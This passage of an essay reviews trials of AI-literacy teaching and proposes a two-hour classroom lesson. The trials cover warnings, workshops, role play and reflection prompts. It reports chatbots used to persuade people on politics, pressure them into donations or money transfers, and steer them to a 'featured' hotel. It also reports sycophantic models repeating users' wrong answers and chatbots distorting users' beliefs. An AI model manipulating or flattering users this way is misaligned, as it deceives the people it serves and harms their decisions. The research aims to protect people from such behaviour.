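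A warning had a much larger effect on political opinions. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans, in which language models argued against participants' views on housing policy or one of 15 other political topics. Some participants first read a paragraph explaining that developers or others can prompt a model to persuade, and that models "may present information in a biased or selective way". Without the warning, opinions moved about 8 points on a 100-point scale. The warning cut that movement by about 48% (uncertainty range 37% to 60%). When Orchinik and Rand pooled the results in points instead of percentages, the reduction was about 2 points.

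Telling people which way the model would argue had no measurable effect beyond that of the general warning. Encouragingly, the warning didn't significantly lower people's trust in generative AI as a whole. But every model in these experiments was being used to persuade people, so the warning was always true. Orchinik and Rand didn't test whether it would also make people resist a fair and accurate answer, and nobody can apply the break-even rule without knowing how much it does.

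Resisting persuasion may also be easier than spotting an error. People who doubt a political argument can keep the opinion they already had, but if they doubt the classification of an unfamiliar shape, they still have to classify it themselves, and the warning doesn't help them do that.

### Having people practise

The best classroom evidence comes from a two-hour workshop at a French middle school. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani et al., 2026) compared 76 pupils who attended the workshop with 40 who didn't, all in classes where pupils are typically 13 to 15. The workshop covered how language models write and why a fluent answer can be wrong. The class then discussed common faults in chatbot answers, and small groups practised on tasks unrelated to the later test. Each group started with a goal and a draft question for the chatbot. They predicted whether the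 question would produce a good answer, tried it, judged the result, and then revised the question or asked another.

Two days later, pupils solved six science problems with a chatbot's help. Each problem came with a suggested question, and half of these questions lacked information the chatbot needed.

| | Attended the workshop | Did not attend |
|---|---|---|
| Used the suggested question when it was incomplete | 51.5% | 66.7% |
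| Used the suggested question when it was complete | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Asked a follow-up after using an incomplete question | 59.2% | 27.9% |
| Average score out of 20 | 11.4 | 10.3 |

The workshop pupils' judgements of whether the chatbot's answers were correct also depended more on whether the question had been complete. Pupils' self-reports in questionnaires on AI and on their own thinking did not predict their behaviour or their scores.

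This result is promising but fragile. Clerc and colleagues assigned whole classes according to the timetable, so one group may already have been better at science. They analysed the results by pupil rather than by class, which probably makes the differences look more certain than they are. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test. The difference in scores only just reached statistical significance, and the difference in d′ for telling complete questions from incomplete ones (0.53 against 0.28) did not.

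The workshop also didn't teach pupils to check facts against other sources, which is a large part of the minimum. They did learn to keep asking when an answer wasn't good enough, which is a useful start, but a follow-up question to the same chatbot isn't an independent check.

*Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) used role play instead. For about 15 minutes, adults in the United States played a language model in training. They predicted the next word, imitated sample answers and chose the response that would earn the higher reward, while a score showed how they were doing. A control group watched a video on the history of AI. All 274 participants then talked to a chatbot that asked for a charity donation, tried to get money out of them for no particular cause, or steered them towards a "featured" hotel.

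The odds of being persuaded were 42% lower after the role play. In a group where half would otherwise give in, about 37% would do so after the role play, which is a smaller drop than 42% fewer people. The true effect could be much smaller, since the uncertainty range runs from 65% lower odds to only 4% lower. No real money changed hands. People also became more resistant to the charity and the hotel, so Fan and colleagues accept that they may have taught general resistance.

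The role play is some evidence against the view that explaining tokens changes no decisions, because it taught the mechanics of training and people then behaved differently. But it also included examples of manipulation, and the control group only watched a video, so it isn't clear that learning the mechanics made the difference. Participants rated their own AI literacy higher afterwards, but this increase didn't explain their resistance.

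Practice in asking better questions may not lead to better decisions. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) tried to protect people from sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with the user. Sixty adults ranked items by usefulness in imaginary survival situations, discussed the ranking with GPT-4o and then gave a final ranking. Between the early and late tasks, everyone watched a short video on AI literacy and sycophancy. Then 28 learned general tips for writing prompts, while 32 learned to leave out their own assumptions, ask for criticism and request evidence.

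After the special training, the chatbot was much less likely to put a user's wrong item in exactly the same place in its own ranking. But it repeated just as many of the wrong items overall, and people's final rankings were no more accurate. Since both groups had seen the video, the trial can't show what effect the video had.

This experiment suggests changing one of the habits for people who aren't experts. Writing down their own answer before they ask is still sensible, but they shouldn't show it to the chatbot. People who began with worse rankings got worse advice, partly because their mistakes carried over into the chatbot's answer.

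The largest fall in over-reliance came from prompting students to reflect just before they decided. Ren (2026), in *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance*, randomly assigned 342 Chinese undergraduates to work alone, with ChatGPT, or with ChatGPT and a brief prompt to reflect before giving a final answer. Students first wrote their own answer, and those with ChatGPT could then question it for up to three turns. Students who used ChatGPT without the reflection prompt accepted 62.4% of its wrong recommendations, compared with 39.7% for those who received the prompt. Those without the prompt were also less aware of how much ChatGPT had influenced them.

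Ren reports that reflection didn't lead students to reject the chatbot's advice indiscriminately. By the break-even rule, though, if 5% of a chatbot's answers are wrong and both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, rejecting just 1.2 percentage points more of the right answers would cancel the benefit. The prompt to reflect appeared during the task, and the study didn't test whether students would later reflect without one.

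### What the more successful formats share

| Trial | What people did | When they used it | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puppart and Aru | Read a text about ChatGPT | Same session | More right advice rejected; no clear fall in wrong advice accepted |
| Peters and Scharlau | Read an instruction to be cautious | Same session | No improvement |
| Ayre and colleagues | Watched an animation or looked at images | Same session | Intentions, knowledge and trust; behaviour not measured |
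| Orchinik and Rand | Read a warning about persuasion | Same session | Opinions moved about half as far |
| Koyuturk and colleagues | Learned ways to avoid flattery | Same session | Less exact copying by the chatbot; decisions no better |
| Fan and colleagues | Played a model in training | Same session | Lower odds of being persuaded |
| Clerc and colleagues | Practised judging and improving answers | Two days later | More follow-up questions, slightly better scores |
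| Ren | Reflected before a final answer | During the task | Less wrong advice accepted |

Teaching seems to change what people do when it gives them something specific to do or look for, and they make the decision soon afterwards. The French pupils had practised asking again when an answer fell short, and Ren's students had to stop at a particular moment. General information about AI, or general instructions to doubt it, mostly changed how people felt.

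This is only a reasonable guess. None of these trials compared an hour of reading with an hour of practice on the same material, and the learners' ages and the tasks differed between formats. Two results also don't fit the pattern. Chiang and Yin changed behaviour with a text alone, though it named a specific condition in which the system would fail. The training against flattery gave people specific things to do but didn't improve their decisions. The school trials of lateral reading do fit, since several hours of practice got students to leave the page, but those lessons dealt with websites.

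The biggest unknown is how long the effects last. The longest delay in the table is two days, in Clerc and colleagues' trial, which is too short to show whether people formed a habit.

### A two-hour lesson

A teacher who wants to build on these results could divide a two-hour lesson as follows. Before the lesson, each learner writes down four questions and their correct answers about a subject they know well.

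| Minutes | What the class does | How well researchers have tested it |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | Judge ten saved chatbot answers, some right and some wrong | This measures where learners start; it teaches little |
| 10–30 | Put their own questions to a chatbot, then rate a neighbour's answers without knowing which are right | Untested |
| 30–45 | Hear why obscure facts go wrong more often; trace the source of one generated picture and one odd-looking real photograph | The French workshop explained how models fail; the picture exercise is untested |
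| 45–55 | Sort requests into accept, verify, or ask a person | Similar material changed intentions; its effect on behaviour is untested |
| 55–90 | Work through requests in small groups, then open a source outside the chat | The group work resembles the French workshop, and lateral reading has its own trials; the combination is untested |
| 90–110 | Decide on new saved answers after a moment's reflection, and find out at once whether they were right | Reflection worked during a task, and feedback worked together with payment; a lasting effect is untested |
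| 110–120 | Write one rule for a decision they expect to make, and the name of someone to ask | Untested |

*From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (Komissarov, 2026) makes the best case for letting learners catch a chatbot's mistakes themselves. It draws on inoculation theory, which holds that a mild dose of misleading material helps people resist a stronger one later. On this view, a student who has been fooled by an invented reference is better protected than one who has only heard that models invent them. Komissarov uses the choice between accepting, verifying and escalating (taking the question to a human expert) in his own courses. He acknowledges that nobody has tested the theory on AI mistakes and that his classroom observations are informal.

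The group work needs requests with something missing, such as "How much paint do I need for my bedroom?" This request lets learners practise accepting an answer, verifying a figure and taking a question to a person. They predict what the chatbot will do without the size of the walls, try it, and then add the measurements and the number of coats. They check the arithmetic with a calculator and the coverage per litre against the tin. The teacher then mentions that the house dates from the 1930s and that the old paint is flaking. Old paint may contain lead, and sanding it can release poisonous dust, so learners should now stop and have someone test it.

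For the reflection exercise, learners could ask themselves, "What do I have besides the chatbot's word?" This wording is also untested, but a learner who answers "nothing" can see the need to look for other evidence. The saved answers need to include plenty of correct ones, or the class may start rejecting correct answers more often, as the Estonian students did.

A teacher who has only one hour should keep the group work and the reflection exercise and cut the rest to a few minutes. A school with several classes can also teach half of them now and the other half six weeks later, and test everyone just before the second group starts. This design, which most researchers haven't used, provides a comparison group and a delayed test, and every pupil still gets the lesson.

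### When the trouble is what people want

Some critics doubt that any lesson can help much, because people's wishes are stronger than their knowledge. 4TU. Ethics and Technology's *I know very well, but all the same…*, a November 2026 post on a blog run by four Dutch technical universities, begins with ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's 1960s program that imitated a therapist. His secretary had watched him build it for months and knew it was only a program, but after a few exchanges with it, she asked him to leave the room.

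The post is a reply to the critical AI literacies of Olivia Guest and colleagues. Guest's page *Critical AI*, on olivia.science, describes these as the knowledge a person needs for "an expert-level critical perspective". If that knowledge doesn't protect people from harmful attachment to a chatbot, two hours in a classroom won't either.

Well-informed people do become attached to chatbots. In *Your Chatbot Is Not Your Friend*, Gleick describes how the biologist Richard Dawkins, who keeps up with the philosophy of consciousness, came to think of the chatbot Claude as a friend. Komissarov cites some evidence from ordinary users as well. Sharma and colleagues searched 1.5 million conversations with Claude for cases in which a chatbot might distort people's beliefs or take over their decisions. Fewer than one in a thousand conversations were severe cases, but users gave higher ratings to conversations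 with more potential for this kind of harm.

The objection is strong for attachment, which a course on checking answers shouldn't promise to prevent. But attachment doesn't require a false belief. Weizenbaum's secretary could have known exactly what ELIZA was and still wanted to talk to it in private. Someone who asks whether a mushroom is poisonous has good reason to want the truth, and would benefit from a better way of checking the answer.

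Wishes can also distort people's judgment on factual questions. A forager who has spent all morning in the woods hopes to hear "edible", and someone with a new theory of physics hopes to hear "breakthrough". Learning more about language models may not help either of them. It may help to settle on a rule beforehand, such as "I don't eat anything that an inspector hasn't seen." The lesson therefore ends with a written rule, though no trial has shown that people keep to one when they badly want a different answer.

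Orchinik and Rand's participants argued about politics, where most people care which side is right, and a single paragraph still cut the shift in their opinions by about half. This is evidence against the strongest version of the objection, that knowledge is useless once people's feelings are involved. It doesn't show that a paragraph would help someone who is lonely and talks to a chatbot every night.

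### Whether teaching lets the makers off

Another objection is that AI literacy makes users responsible for faults in a product that somebody else designed and profits from. In *Why We Need to Destroy the Illusion of Speaking to A Human*, Diefenbach and Ullrich (2026) argue that talking to a chatbot feels so much like talking to a person that it encourages misleading ideas about AI, and they treat this as an ethical problem for designers. Bhat and Long blame features such as simulated typing and an affirming tone for an illusion of care, and propose principles for building AI literacy into the product. Long co-wrote the 2020 definition of AI literacy that most later work builds on, so the objection also comes from people who see value in teaching it.

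In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered medical questions with and without a language model, which raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. They followed the model's advice more often when it came with a supporting citation, whether the advice was right or wrong. Doctors who had been wrong adopted correct advice 77% of the time with a citation and 34% without one, while doctors who had been right resisted wrong advice 35% of the time with a citation and 92% without one. The answers with citations may also have differed in other ways, but the citations seem to have undone much of the doctors' resistance despite their years of medical training. Two hours of general teaching seems unlikely to protect a layperson better.

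Design can also do things a lesson can't. A developer could put Ren's pause for reflection in front of every user, including the many who will never take a course, much as Liao and Sundar made some people click a verification button before continuing. Koyuturk and colleagues found that better prompts didn't stop a model from repeating users' mistakes, and they call for changes to the systems themselves.

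All this is a good reason to demand more from developers, but it doesn't weaken the case for teaching. People have to judge answers from the chatbots available now. They also use tools from many companies, including image generators that add no mark to their pictures, and a rule that binds one developer won't improve the rest. Even a very well-designed chatbot can't take account of what the user leaves out. And if users do prefer the conversations that serve them worst, a company guided by user ratings has little reason to fix the problem unless customers or regulators insist.

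The objection should still change how people teach and how institutions use the results. A teacher shouldn't treat a learner who believed a convincing false answer as careless. An employer shouldn't buy a tool that staff can't check and then offer a training certificate as the safeguard. A class that finds a serious mistake can report it to the chatbot's developer, which can correct it for other users.
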